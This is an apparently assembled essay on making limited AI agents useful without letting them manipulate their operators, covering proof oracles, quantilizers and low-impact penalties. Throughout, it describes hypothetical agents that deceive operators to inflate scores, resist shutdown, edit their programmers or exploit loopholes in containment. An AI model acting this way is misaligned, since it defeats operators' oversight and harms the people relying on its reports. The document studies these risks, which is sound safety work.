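# Can a safe but useless AI agent be made useful by limiting what it may manipulate?

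## What would it mean to make a safe but useless agent useful?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions to reach a goal. The goal may be a score, such as points in a game, or an instruction in plain English, such as "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon". Its operators are the people who instruct, supervise and correct it, and who can switch it off. Agents differ in their optimisation power, which is how far they can push the world towards outcomes that score highly on their goals. A thermostat has very little, while a chess program has an enormous amount on the board and none elsewhere.

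Optimisation power makes an agent useful, but it also makes a badly stated goal harmful. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A powerful agent might paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car, or use poisonous paint because it costs less. An agent that only takes the null action, which is to do nothing, would avoid these mistakes but would not paint any cars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a sponge as his example of a perfectly safe object in MIRI's *AGI ruin*.

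### The theorem-proving oracle

A sponge is safe because it is weak. Yudkowsky also described a machine that might be safe despite being far more intelligent than any person. It is a kind of oracle, an AI that only answers questions. He reached it through an imagined conversation in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an article on Arbital, which was a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety. Alice proposes sealing an oracle in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth. Bob objects that the AI's computations affect the currents in its transistors, which affect the radio waves. Alice adds three layers of simulation and withholds all facts about the hardware. Bob answers that the AI can still manipulate the human who reads its answers. Alice keeps it ignorant of humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a good deal about them from its own code. She then limits the answers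 to a few bits and fixes when they arrive, so that the timing carries no message. But if the question is which of two policies is better for the world, even one bit can steer history towards a hostile AI, and nobody can check the answer.

In her last design, Alice gives up on questions of that sort. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may output only a formal proof of it. A sealed checker then outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and no human sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but says that the AI is now useless.

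The safety rests on the fact that a short, simple program can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it, because every step must follow from the axioms by a fixed rule. *Provably safe systems* (2023) builds a much larger programme on the same fact, so that people can rely on a machine-checked proof whatever the aims of the AI that found it. A 1 from the checker is therefore trustworthy, but a 0 may mean either that the theorem has no proof or that the AI withheld one. A reader's comment under the Arbital dialogue points out that an AI which sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. Even so, the channel is very narrow, and in Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* Yudkowsky claims only that it is possible that such an oracle has no kinds of option its builders have failed to think of.

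He adds the condition that nobody can hack the checker, which is a real engineering problem. Mathematicians already check AI-written proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists SafeVerify, which compares a submitted file with a target file stating the theorems to be proved. This is close to Alice's arrangement. Such tools vary in how well they resist a dishonest prover. In a Lean community discussion in February 2026, James E. Hanson rated the checker Comparator much more airtight than lean4checker because its designers had hostile input in mind and it runs the files in a sandbox.

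Such a machine would be useless by Yudkowsky's measure, which is whether an AI helps to prevent a catastrophe caused by other AIs. He wrote that nobody has stated a plan for saving the world that lacks only the knowledge of which theorems are provable. Nor could humanity agree to build only proof oracles forever. Bob concedes that the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he thinks it would have advanced MIRI's own research by only a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. If the oracle could suggest theorems too, it would no longer be safe, because it would have a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people design later AIs.

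A machine that advances mathematics by decades is very useful by any ordinary standard. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the one-bit design beyond mathematics to every problem in the class NP, meaning yes-or-no questions where a quick calculation can confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. One example is whether a set of delivery routes exists that fits a given budget. In a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, Yudkowsky said that a superhuman prover looked a lot easier to build than other powerful AIs, and that he would switch to that line of work if a proof alone could save the world. The post also proposes earning a fortune with such a prover and spending it on an agency to police dangerous AI research. The agency would first use the prover to attack common forms of cryptography, so even a well-sealed oracle can do harm through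 the people who use its results.

Yudkowsky framed the difficulty as an open problem he called relevant limited AI: find a job that a limited AI could do and that would make great progress against the danger from advanced AI. He suggested three possibilities. The job might have an end state that is exceptionally easy to specify. It might suit an agent that runs on a known algorithm and does not improve itself. Or the agent might have few enough options for people to contain it, with one of them still being a solution that nobody could otherwise find. By 2022, in *AGI ruin*, he had concluded that no job fits. Eric Drexler was more hopeful. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives language translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent, or far better than any human.

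### The proposal, and what it must forbid

Curing a serious disease is a lower standard than saving the world, but it would be useful enough for most people, and it takes far more than a sponge or a proof checker can do. The proposal is to let an agent act with great optimisation power on one part of the world, such as the disease, while giving it no ability or no reason to manipulate another part, such as its operators. The protected part is whatever the designers want the agent not to manipulate. If the limit holds, the operators keep their own judgement and can still correct the agent or switch it off when something else goes wrong.

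Influence is any causal effect the agent has on something, intended or not. Manipulation is influence on a thing or a person that the agent uses as a means to its goal. When the agent reports that a compound shrinks tumours in mice, it influences the operators, who change their beliefs and order a trial. No useful agent can avoid this kind of influence, because the operators wanted the report in order to act on it. Silence would influence them too, since they might cut the budget after a week without results. A rule that the agent must never influence its operators would therefore forbid even the null action.

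An agent manipulates its operators when its plan relies on its effect on them, for instance when it words a report so that they will not switch it off. In practice, manipulation is hard to separate from honest explanation. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a reposted list of safety principles that Yudkowsky wrote for a work of fiction, includes a warning that an agent trying to explain a plan too complicated for people to follow is choosing words to put the operators' brains into a state that counts as "understanding". That description fits both an honest explanation and a con trick. The definition above also covers an agent that asks a nurse for a blood sample, since the agent is using the nurse as a means. A workable limit on manipulating people therefore needs a narrower definition.

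### Why an innocent goal can give a reason to manipulate people

An agent with the goal "cure this disease" may not leave its operators alone, even though the goal doesn't mention them. It may have instrumental reasons to act on them, which are reasons to do one thing because it helps to bring about another. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives an everyday example. Nearly everybody on an aeroplane has bought a ticket because they needed one to get where they wanted to go, and none of them needed a special drive to buy tickets.

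In the standard model, an agent with goal *U* compares the policies open to it and picks the policy *π* with the highest E[*U* | *π*], the expected value of *U* if it follows *π*. Even if *U* doesn't mention the operators, they enter the calculation because what they do changes how much *U* the agent can get. The disease agent's operators can switch it off, after which it cures nobody. They also decide how many laboratories it may use, and they probably record its successes. So the agent could score higher by making them reluctant to switch it off, generous with laboratories, or careless in their records. Yudkowsky calls a kind of strategy instrumentally convergent when most goals favour it in this way. Carlsmith (2021) makes the point more generally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that agents far more intelligent than people would plausibly have such incentives to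 seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic.

The record-keeping case can be explained without the concept of power. Yudkowsky imagines two people teaching an agent to fetch strawberries. One holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera, and the other presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Two goals fit this training equally well: "strawberries" and "whatever makes the second person press the button". An agent that has learned the second goal has a reason to study that person's psychology and get the button pressed without any strawberries.

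The argument concerns what happens by default, and Arbital lists exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not use superconductors, even if most other agents would find them useful. An agent also needs more reason to adopt a strategy than that it would help. A traveller could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but wouldn't if another seller charged $400. Similarly, an agent has an overall reason to manipulate its operators only if doing so works better than every honest alternative, which it may not when honest work is easy and deception is risky. The agent must also understand that people affect its results. In 2016 Yudkowsky thought machine-learning programs were still well short of showing such behaviour. That is less reassuring now because developers train every large language model to predict what individual humans will write,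 as MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) observes.

### Four meanings of a limit

Proposals to keep an agent away from its operators work in quite different ways, and they fail in different ways too.

**The agent lacks the means.** Alice's chamber on the Moon and a computer with no network connection are both limits of this sort. The agent may have every reason to reach people, but it has no channel for doing so. The limit fails if the designers overlook a channel, and for the disease agent they must deliberately leave one open so that somebody can read the results.

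**The agent lacks the knowledge.** MIRI sketches a medical example. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. A second AI would learn from those facts alone, without being taught about human psychology, programming or the wider world. MIRI thinks this could conceivably yield cures for cancer before the first warning signs appeared, though it would rather nobody tried. MIRI does not expect the second AI to stay ignorant, because an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually infer the larger world behind the medical facts.

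**The agent has no reason to manipulate.** It may know all about its operators and be able to affect them, but doing so does not improve its score. For the strawberry agent, Yudkowsky suggests tying the goal to a link between the objects and the button that must not run through the person pressing it. The hard part is building a goal with exactly this property.

**Designers penalise manipulation or large side effects.** The agent can still gain from manipulation, but it loses points for it, or for any large change to the world. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods the neighbourhood. A penalty on large side effects would favour using a bucket. The agent will accept the penalty whenever the gain is larger, and it may try to evade the measurement, for example by altering people's brains so that they do not notice what it has done.

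### How much power, and where

Some limits reduce how much optimisation power the agent uses. Under what Yudkowsky calls mild optimisation, an agent asked to paint one car pink paints it reasonably well and stops. Other limits restrict what the agent uses that power for. The fictional list contains several of these: the agent should think only about subjects its designers have expressly allowed, keep those subjects apart, and not model other minds in detail.

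The disease proposal limits where the agent searches, but not how hard. It would allow an intense search through possible drugs and no search through ways to handle the operators. This is attractive because finding a cure takes an intense search. But Arbital's *Limited AGI* notes that a general AI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers cannot give it a different level of ability for each. The same presumably goes for molecules and people. Limiting only where the agent searches also leaves the search at full strength, and a strong enough search may find any gap in the limit. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about impact penalties, because an agent that tries as hard as possible to have a small impact is still trying as hard as possible. His list therefore asks for limits on both where the agent searches and how hard.

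### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three kinds of safety measures, using the example of an agent that suddenly gets access to the Internet. If its designers have directed it successfully, it does good things there, because its goals are right and it understands which actions serve them. If they have limited it, it does nothing with the connection, because nobody has approved the Internet as a subject for it to think about. If they oppose it, they assume it would misbehave, so they cut the cable and put the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting, and to keep opposition as a last defence that may well fail.

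The proposal to protect the operators belongs mainly under limiting. Its designers do not claim to have taught the agent how to treat people well, so they try to keep it from trying to influence people at all. The fit is not exact. Putting an agent that would like to get out in a sealed box is opposition. Yudkowsky counts impact penalties as a hybrid of limiting and giving the agent the right goals. In his shutdown button example, an agent that thinks about the button but does not want to influence whether the operators press it comes under directing, while an agent that never thinks about the button comes under limiting.

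He proposes designing the agent as if it will get Internet access at some unpredictable time, a test that applies regardless of these labels. Suppose the disease agent acquires a way to send its operators private messages. If the lack of a channel was all that restrained it, it can immediately start manipulating them, whereas an agent with nothing to gain from manipulating them goes on testing compounds.

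## Why would safety cost usefulness?

Any limit on an agent rules out some of its plans, and one of those might have been the best. Write *A* for the set of all plans open to the agent, *S* for the smaller set that the limit allows, and *U*(*a*) for the score that plan *a* earns on the agent's goal. Then

max *U*(*a*) over *S* ≤ max *U*(*a*) over *A*.

An unrestricted agent's best possible score is at least as high as a restricted agent's, because the best plan in *S* is also in *A*. The two scores are equal exactly when *S* contains a plan with the highest score in *A*. Otherwise, the limit lowers the best score the agent can reach.

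Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients, and the agent's score is the number of patients its operators record as cured. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Manipulates the operators? | Recorded cures | Real cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 | 0 |
| Test existing drugs | No | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Design a new drug and report the trials honestly | No | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Design the same drug, but exaggerate early results to get more laboratories | Yes | 80,000 | 80,000 |
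| Trick the operators into recording every patient as cured | Yes | 100,000 | 0 |

An unrestricted agent tricks the operators, while an agent that may not manipulate them designs the drug and reports honestly. The restricted agent scores 40,000 lower but cures 60,000 more people. The inequality is about the score, so a limit can lower the score and still give people more of what they wanted.

The limit can also prevent real cures. If nobody could falsify the records, the best remaining plan would be to exaggerate the early results, and forbidding that would leave 20,000 patients uncured. This loss would not occur if the operators had given the agent all the laboratories it could use from the start, because exaggeration would then gain nothing. The inequality also assumes that the agent finds the best plan in any set it searches. A real agent examines only some of its possible plans, and it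 may do better with a smaller set it can search more thoroughly.

A bolder claim is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. This is plausible for open-ended goals such as making money, but it depends on four assumptions. First, the safe agent must have left room for improvement. If the goal was to prove one theorem and the agent proved it, there is none. Second, some unsafe plan must help achieve more of the goal. Third, the goal must count success by unsafe means, which it doesn't if, for example, it counts only cures achieved without deceiving anyone. Fourth, the agents must be capable enough to be dangerous, since practically every agent below some level of ability is safe. Even then, the unsafe agent might achieve only slightly more.

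### Dials

Safety measures can make an agent less useful without forbidding any particular plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that every project to build a very capable AI will have "dials", settings that trade safety against capability. Developers can test a system for another month, which takes staff and computing power away from building the next one. They can have people approve every plan, which slows the agent down and rules out plans that nobody understands. They can deny the agent money and Internet access. They can also make it more cautious about laws and social customs, which will sometimes stop it from doing something very good.

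Byrnes dislikes dials that trade safety against capability, because ambitious or desperate people will turn them towards capability. But he wouldn't reject a proposal just for having one. He asks how large its "alignment tax" is, meaning how much extra time and money the safe version needs. The tax is infinite if an unsafe AI could carry out plans that the safe one couldn't, however much extra time and money it had. Byrnes would reject a proposal outright if its tax were infinite and the safe AI were also too weak to do advanced safety research.

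In a reply, Koen Holtman objected that the lowest tax is not always the best, because governments need dials that they can force selfish developers to use, and a dial is more useful if outsiders can check its setting. Byrnes agreed about checking but still wanted a low tax, because more people will evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, even when the authorities enforce both.

A published analysis of Byrnes's argument criticised it for relying on examples, which can't show that a trade-off between safety and usefulness is unavoidable. The analysis suggested looking for a project with no trade-off. Everyone involved would have to agree that more testing or supervision was pointless. They might agree because the system could fool any test, but they would then face another trade-off in deciding whether to release it. Or they might all be certain that the system was safe, which is very unlikely. This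 is a good argument that some trade-off will always exist, but it doesn't show how much usefulness will be lost. The loss may be small compared with the benefit, as with a month of extra testing before the release of a cure.

### Turning down the power everywhere

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose optimisation power can be adjusted. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. It starts from a trusted distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, for instance according to how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person. As *q* shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximiser, an agent that always takes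 the highest-scoring action, except that it never takes an action the person had no chance of taking.

MIRI imagines an AI meant to cure cancer that could lower the cancer rate by giving people some other fatal illness. People would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it either, even if the plan scored highly on a badly stated goal. An agent that accepts any good-enough result might build a maximiser to do its work, since that is a very good way to get such a result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such delegation is rare in the trusted distribution.

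The design comes with a guarantee. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 any cost that the stated goal leaves out. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every action, *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*, because the quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by at most 1/*q* and drops the others.
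2. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives E[*c*] under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c*] under *D*.

Suppose a person's actions would cause a catastrophe one time in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what the catastrophe is. A maximiser has no such guarantee, because if the catastrophic action scores highest, it takes that action every time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score.

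*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with agents trained to maximise a flawed score in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score points forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was also clearly better than imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a task about driving a car up a hill. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments give the guarantee little support.

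### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people would cause the catastrophe one time in a hundred, the guarantee allows a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 to cause it every time. Developers also need a way to obtain the distribution. A comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, treats the design more as a theoretical tool than as something people could build.

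Repeated decisions are a bigger problem. A risk of one in ten thousand per action grows to nearly 10% over a thousand independent actions. The risk can grow much faster if a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose it takes ten unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each with probability 0.1, so the person completes the sequence one time in ten billion. But if the unusual step always scores highest, a quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.1 separately at each step takes it every time, and the catastrophe is certain. Applying *q* once to a complete plan would avoid this, but the designers would need a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to get.

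The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects can be bad but not good. Carey's *When to use quantilization* considers what happens when they can be very good or very bad. People's actions may then look harmless on average because a few large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so its losses have no limit, and only pure imitation still has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

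Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, similarly penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, as a comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. But the penalty applies to the average difference and doesn't cap how much likelier each action may become. A rare and harmful action with a high enough score could still become common, so Taylor's guarantee doesn't apply.

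For the disease agent, the most serious problem is that the inequality in the first line of the proof applies to good actions too. Suppose a person would think of the right molecule one time in a billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 proposes it at most one time in ten million. Lowering *q* makes the cure more likely, but it weakens the guarantee against catastrophe by the same factor. Because the same *q* applies to every action, no setting makes the agent search hard for molecules but only weakly for ways to influence the operators.

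### Limiting where the power goes

Taylor suggested a variant that would get closer to this, which she called targeted-impact quantilization. The agent keeps its impact low in one chosen domain but may have a large impact elsewhere. MIRI says this might capture much of the benefit of maximisation without a matching increase in cost. If the low-impact domain were the operators, it would amount to the disease proposal.

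Such a limit barely reduces an agent's usefulness if the steps that lead to a useful result differ from the steps that lead to disaster. The essay *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022) argues that they usually do. Taking over the world involves a lot of work, such as disabling the military, that has nothing to do with making paperclips, so designers can forbid that work without hindering an agent that runs a paperclip factory. A drug designer has to predict how molecules bind to proteins, but it has no obvious need to frighten the people who fund the laboratory.

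titotal is replying to a familiar game. Someone proposes a goal for an AI, and an opponent finds a way for the AI to reach it by killing everybody. The first player adds a constraint, the opponent finds a loophole, and after a few rounds everyone concludes that the exercise is hopeless. titotal says this conclusion assumes that the chance of a takeover stays high however many constraints designers add. If each constraint makes a takeover harder, the chance might fall from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, and adding constraints would be more like removing bugs from a program. The loopholes don't all have to be impossible. They only have to be hard enough that the agent does better by doing its job.

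One of titotal's suggestions is to cap the goal. An agent with a paperclip factory and the goal of making exactly one paperclip has little reason to conquer anyone. In the disease example, designers could give full marks for 60,000 recorded cures and no extra marks for more. Honest drug design would then score as highly as tricking the operators, so the limit on manipulation would not lower the agent's score. The agent might still prefer to trick them if that made reaching 60,000 more certain. titotal recognises a version of this problem, in which an agent disables people to remove a small chance that they will switch it off before it finishes. The essay therefore combines the cap with a deadline, a budget and a ban on causing deaths.

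A commenter, Mauricio, objected that such constraints produce safe agents that aren't very capable. An agent with only small goals can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to split into small goals, and a short deadline rules out long-term planning. titotal replied that even loose constraints make a takeover much less attractive. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly limit a manufacturer, but it removes nearly all of what an agent could gain by turning the universe into paperclips.

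A commenter called Lumpyproletariat raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that constraints can fail together because the same people thought of them. If a red brick wall has a 50% chance of stopping an attacker, building a blue one behind it doesn't cut the chance of a breach to 25%, because an attacker who gets over one will probably get over the other. titotal answered that AI designers, unlike wall builders, also build the attacker and can shape its goals. That is true only if they can give an agent the goal they intended. The essay deals mainly with choosing a safe goal and leaves open how to get an AI to adopt it.

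### If everything is connected

A paperclip factory is a fairly simple example. The argument against titotal's optimism is that the real world is a rich domain, with too many interacting parts for anyone to list all the ways they affect each other. A search for drugs needs electricity, patients, money and permission, all of which people control. If every plan for finding a cure depends on people, protecting them from manipulation could rule out many of the best plans, including some that nobody would have recognised as manipulation.

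In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model that shows how even a simple connection between regions of the universe can matter. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model before criticising it. The agent assigns a value to the state of each region and tries to maximise the total over time. Events in one region don't directly affect another, but the agent can move resources between them. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources the agent put in and sometimes yields more.

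Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if an agent doesn't care about a region, getting more resources out of it than the agent puts in doesn't lower the agent's score. If the extra resources would raise its score elsewhere, every best strategy involves taking resources from that region. The same holds for a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

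The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. At each step, every 1 earns the agent points equal to the weight of its region. If the region with the disease has weight 5 and the region where the operators live has weight 0, the agent destroys the operators' 1s whenever it can use the energy on the disease, gaining 5 points per step for each 1 destroyed. If the operators' region has weight 1, the agent still gains 4 points per step, so the operators still lose their resources.

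### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks theorems of this kind show much less than people claim. They appear in arguments that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

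He points out that the designers choose the weights in the bit universe. If they give the operators' region a large weight, the agent moves resources into that region instead of out of it. The theorems give no reason to expect a small weight. He also complains that the model treats the agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He makes related criticisms of a later theorem about agents that avoid shutdown.

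Thorstad suggests some simple remedies. An agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability or its square. In the table above, if tricking the operators had a probability of 0.1, multiplying by the probability would reduce its value from 100,000 to 10,000, below the 60,000 for honest work. But a plan worth ten million with the same probability would still be worth 100,000 after multiplying by the square. Thorstad's other version avoids this problem by having the agent ignore every act whose probability is below some threshold. Both versions depend on good estimates, and a strong search may find acts whose probabilities the agent has estimated wrongly.

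Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that a catastrophe is likely. But his objection is less helpful to designers who want to protect the operators, since an agent can manipulate its operators without coming close to causing a catastrophe. The weight on concern for the operators is also hard to set. It is a single number in the model, but a developer who trains a neural network has no parameter that sets it directly. Even a large weight wouldn't make the agent leave the operators alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that an agent with preferences about a region will probably interfere heavily to get the state it prefers, so an agent that cared a great deal about its operators would have a strong reason to change them.

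## Does it work to penalise the agent for changing the world?

An agent has a reason to change its operators if it cares about them, and to use them if it doesn't. One response is to build a low-impact agent, which loses points for changing the world beyond what its task requires. Its designers don't have to list every possible harm, because nearly every disaster would be a large change.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave such an agent the score

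*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures how much the agent has changed the world, and *μ* sets the price of change.

The task score *u* must have a maximum. Without one, an agent that earned a point for every patient it cured would accept any penalty for seizing the world's hospitals, as long as seizing them let it cure enough people. If *u* can never exceed 1, the agent will never make a change that carries a penalty of more than 1 point, because it would score higher by doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a score near the maximum to be fairly easy to reach, so that the agent has little to gain from further effort.

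### Comparing two worlds

To measure how much an agent has changed the world, its designers must specify what the world would have been like without it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the agent was never turned on. The signal that starts the agent passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. The agent is almost certainly on, but ¬*X* is a real possibility, so the agent can estimate what would have followed from it. The designers also seal the agent in a box so that people can't see whether it is on. Otherwise people would react to seeing it on, and their reactions would count as a change even if the agent did nothing.

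The two worlds can never match exactly, because every action moves atoms, which then move other atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein don't mind if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left. They also excuse large effects that nobody could predict. Suppose the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and swings a close election. They would not call this a high impact, because many other small events could also have swung the election.

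One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Few people care about all of these, but an agent could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Let *V* be a complete list of values for these facts. The penalty is

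*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|,

which is the largest difference that switching on the agent makes to the probability of any such list. The agent estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to take the measurements.

This formula can miss a large change. With billions of facts, each complete list is extremely unlikely in either world. An agent that replaced one wide range of possible futures with a completely different wide range would change each probability only slightly, so *R* would stay close to 0. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the formula and discuss different kinds of measures, such as how much information a later observer would need to tell whether the agent had ever been on.

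The choice of facts matters too. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI slightly unbalances the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everybody would be trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel think this may still be easier to learn than all human values, since people who disagree about what is good often agree about what is important, as Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a big change.

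### Getting a large effect from a low-impact agent

A cure for a common disease would be an enormous change, altering the income of hospitals, the size of the population and the plans of everyone it saved. A low-impact agent therefore has a reason not to develop one. In a section of their paper on this problem, Armstrong and Levinstein made an early attempt to get useful work from a safe but useless agent.

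Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a very large *μ*, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. The agent might stay idle through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next one, and there may be no safe setting in between. Even the news that the agent had done something could affect economic policy and the development of AI, in which case the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact.

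They therefore look for ways to exempt the effect that people want. In the simplest version, the agent sends a message *O*, such as the recipe for a drug, and the penalty becomes

*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*, *O*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*, *O*)|.

This method compares a world in which the agent sent the recipe with one in which the agent was off and a random device happened to print the same recipe. Whatever people do because of the recipe happens in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalised for it. If the agent also bribes a technician, the bribe happens only in the first world, so the agent is penalised. This leaves the message as the agent's only unpenalised way to influence the operators. But a message that manipulates its readers would do so in both worlds and also go unpenalised, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein call it an unsafe output channel.

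A stricter version exempts an announcement of success instead of the message. Suppose the agent recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random device picks one if the agent is off. Later, the operators announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announced that it did. With the agent off, the device picks the best stock one time in a thousand, so the agent has to leave the world looking as it would after such a lucky pick. The same method could choose among a thousand existing drugs. It would help much less with a molecule that nobody would find by chance, because Armstrong and Levinstein want success to be reasonably likely without the agent. Quantilizers have a similar weakness.

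### Two agents and an asteroid

Their most ingenious proposal splits a job between two agents. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if somebody aims it correctly. A single low-impact agent would not help, because saving the planet is a very large impact. So the designers ask one agent for the laser's *x*-coordinate and another for its *y*-coordinate, and they make each agent care only about what would happen if the other were off. The *x*-agent's reasoning has three steps:

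1. If the *y*-agent is off, the laser has the wrong *y*-coordinate.
2. The laser will then miss, whatever *x*-coordinate it has.
3. Giving the correct *x*-coordinate therefore earns the full task score and changes nothing important.

The *y*-agent reaches the same conclusion about its own coordinate. Both agents are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. Neither agent would gain by escaping or hiding something dangerous in its answer, because that would change the world even if the other agent were off.

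Designers might try to split a cure in the same way. One agent could design a drug, and another could design a coating that the drug needs to reach the right cells. Each would treat its own design as useless and therefore harmless. But this fails when the agents can see what is going on. Armstrong and Levinstein say that two robots that could watch each other would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and their behaviour would be unpredictable. An agent that read trial results for the coated drug would be in the same position.

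Armstrong himself found another flaw. The *x*-agent could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the *y*-agent is off and does something completely different if it is on. The penalty covers only worlds in which the *y*-agent is off, so the *x*-agent would not be penalised for what the robot does in the real world. He suggested also requiring that even a superintelligence reading the *x*-agent's output be unable to work out that the *y*-agent's state mattered. He thought this had potential but still had loopholes.

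Readers raised more objections when Armstrong described the scheme online. One pointed out that the *x*-agent must assign some probability to people getting the *y*-coordinate from somewhere else. Others said an agent that suspected a trick might deliberately give a wrong answer, or get rid of the people who could trick it again. Another noticed that an agent that assumes the asteroid will hit can ignore everything that would happen afterwards. It could, for example, run a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, provided the investors wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived.

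The most awkward objection was that the split may be unnecessary. It works only if designers can make an agent act on an assumption that its evidence contradicts, and if they can do that, they could use that ability directly and wouldn't need two coordinates. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without any other large effect" is very hard to define, while low impact is easier to define and a false belief is much easier. He hoped to get the same result by combining low impact with a false belief.

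### How a penalty can create a reason to manipulate

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky asks what might go wrong if an AI had to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, measured against a world in which it took the null action. It might kill enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths the same. This is offsetting, in which an agent cancels the effects of its own success. It might spread across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would otherwise have been, an example of a stasis incentive. Or it might edit its programmers so that they did what they would have done if it had never acted.

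The last of these matters most for protecting the operators, because the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to manipulate them. An agent that only wanted to cure cancer might ignore its operators once it had the cure. A penalised agent would still care about everything they did next, because they will publish the results, hire staff and ask for another cure, and each of these is a difference from the world in which the agent did nothing.

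Suppose a cure earns 1 point, and each listed fact that changes subtracts 0.001. If the operators' reactions to an honest cure change 800 facts, the agent scores 0.2. If it can prevent those reactions by changing only 100 facts, it scores 0.9.

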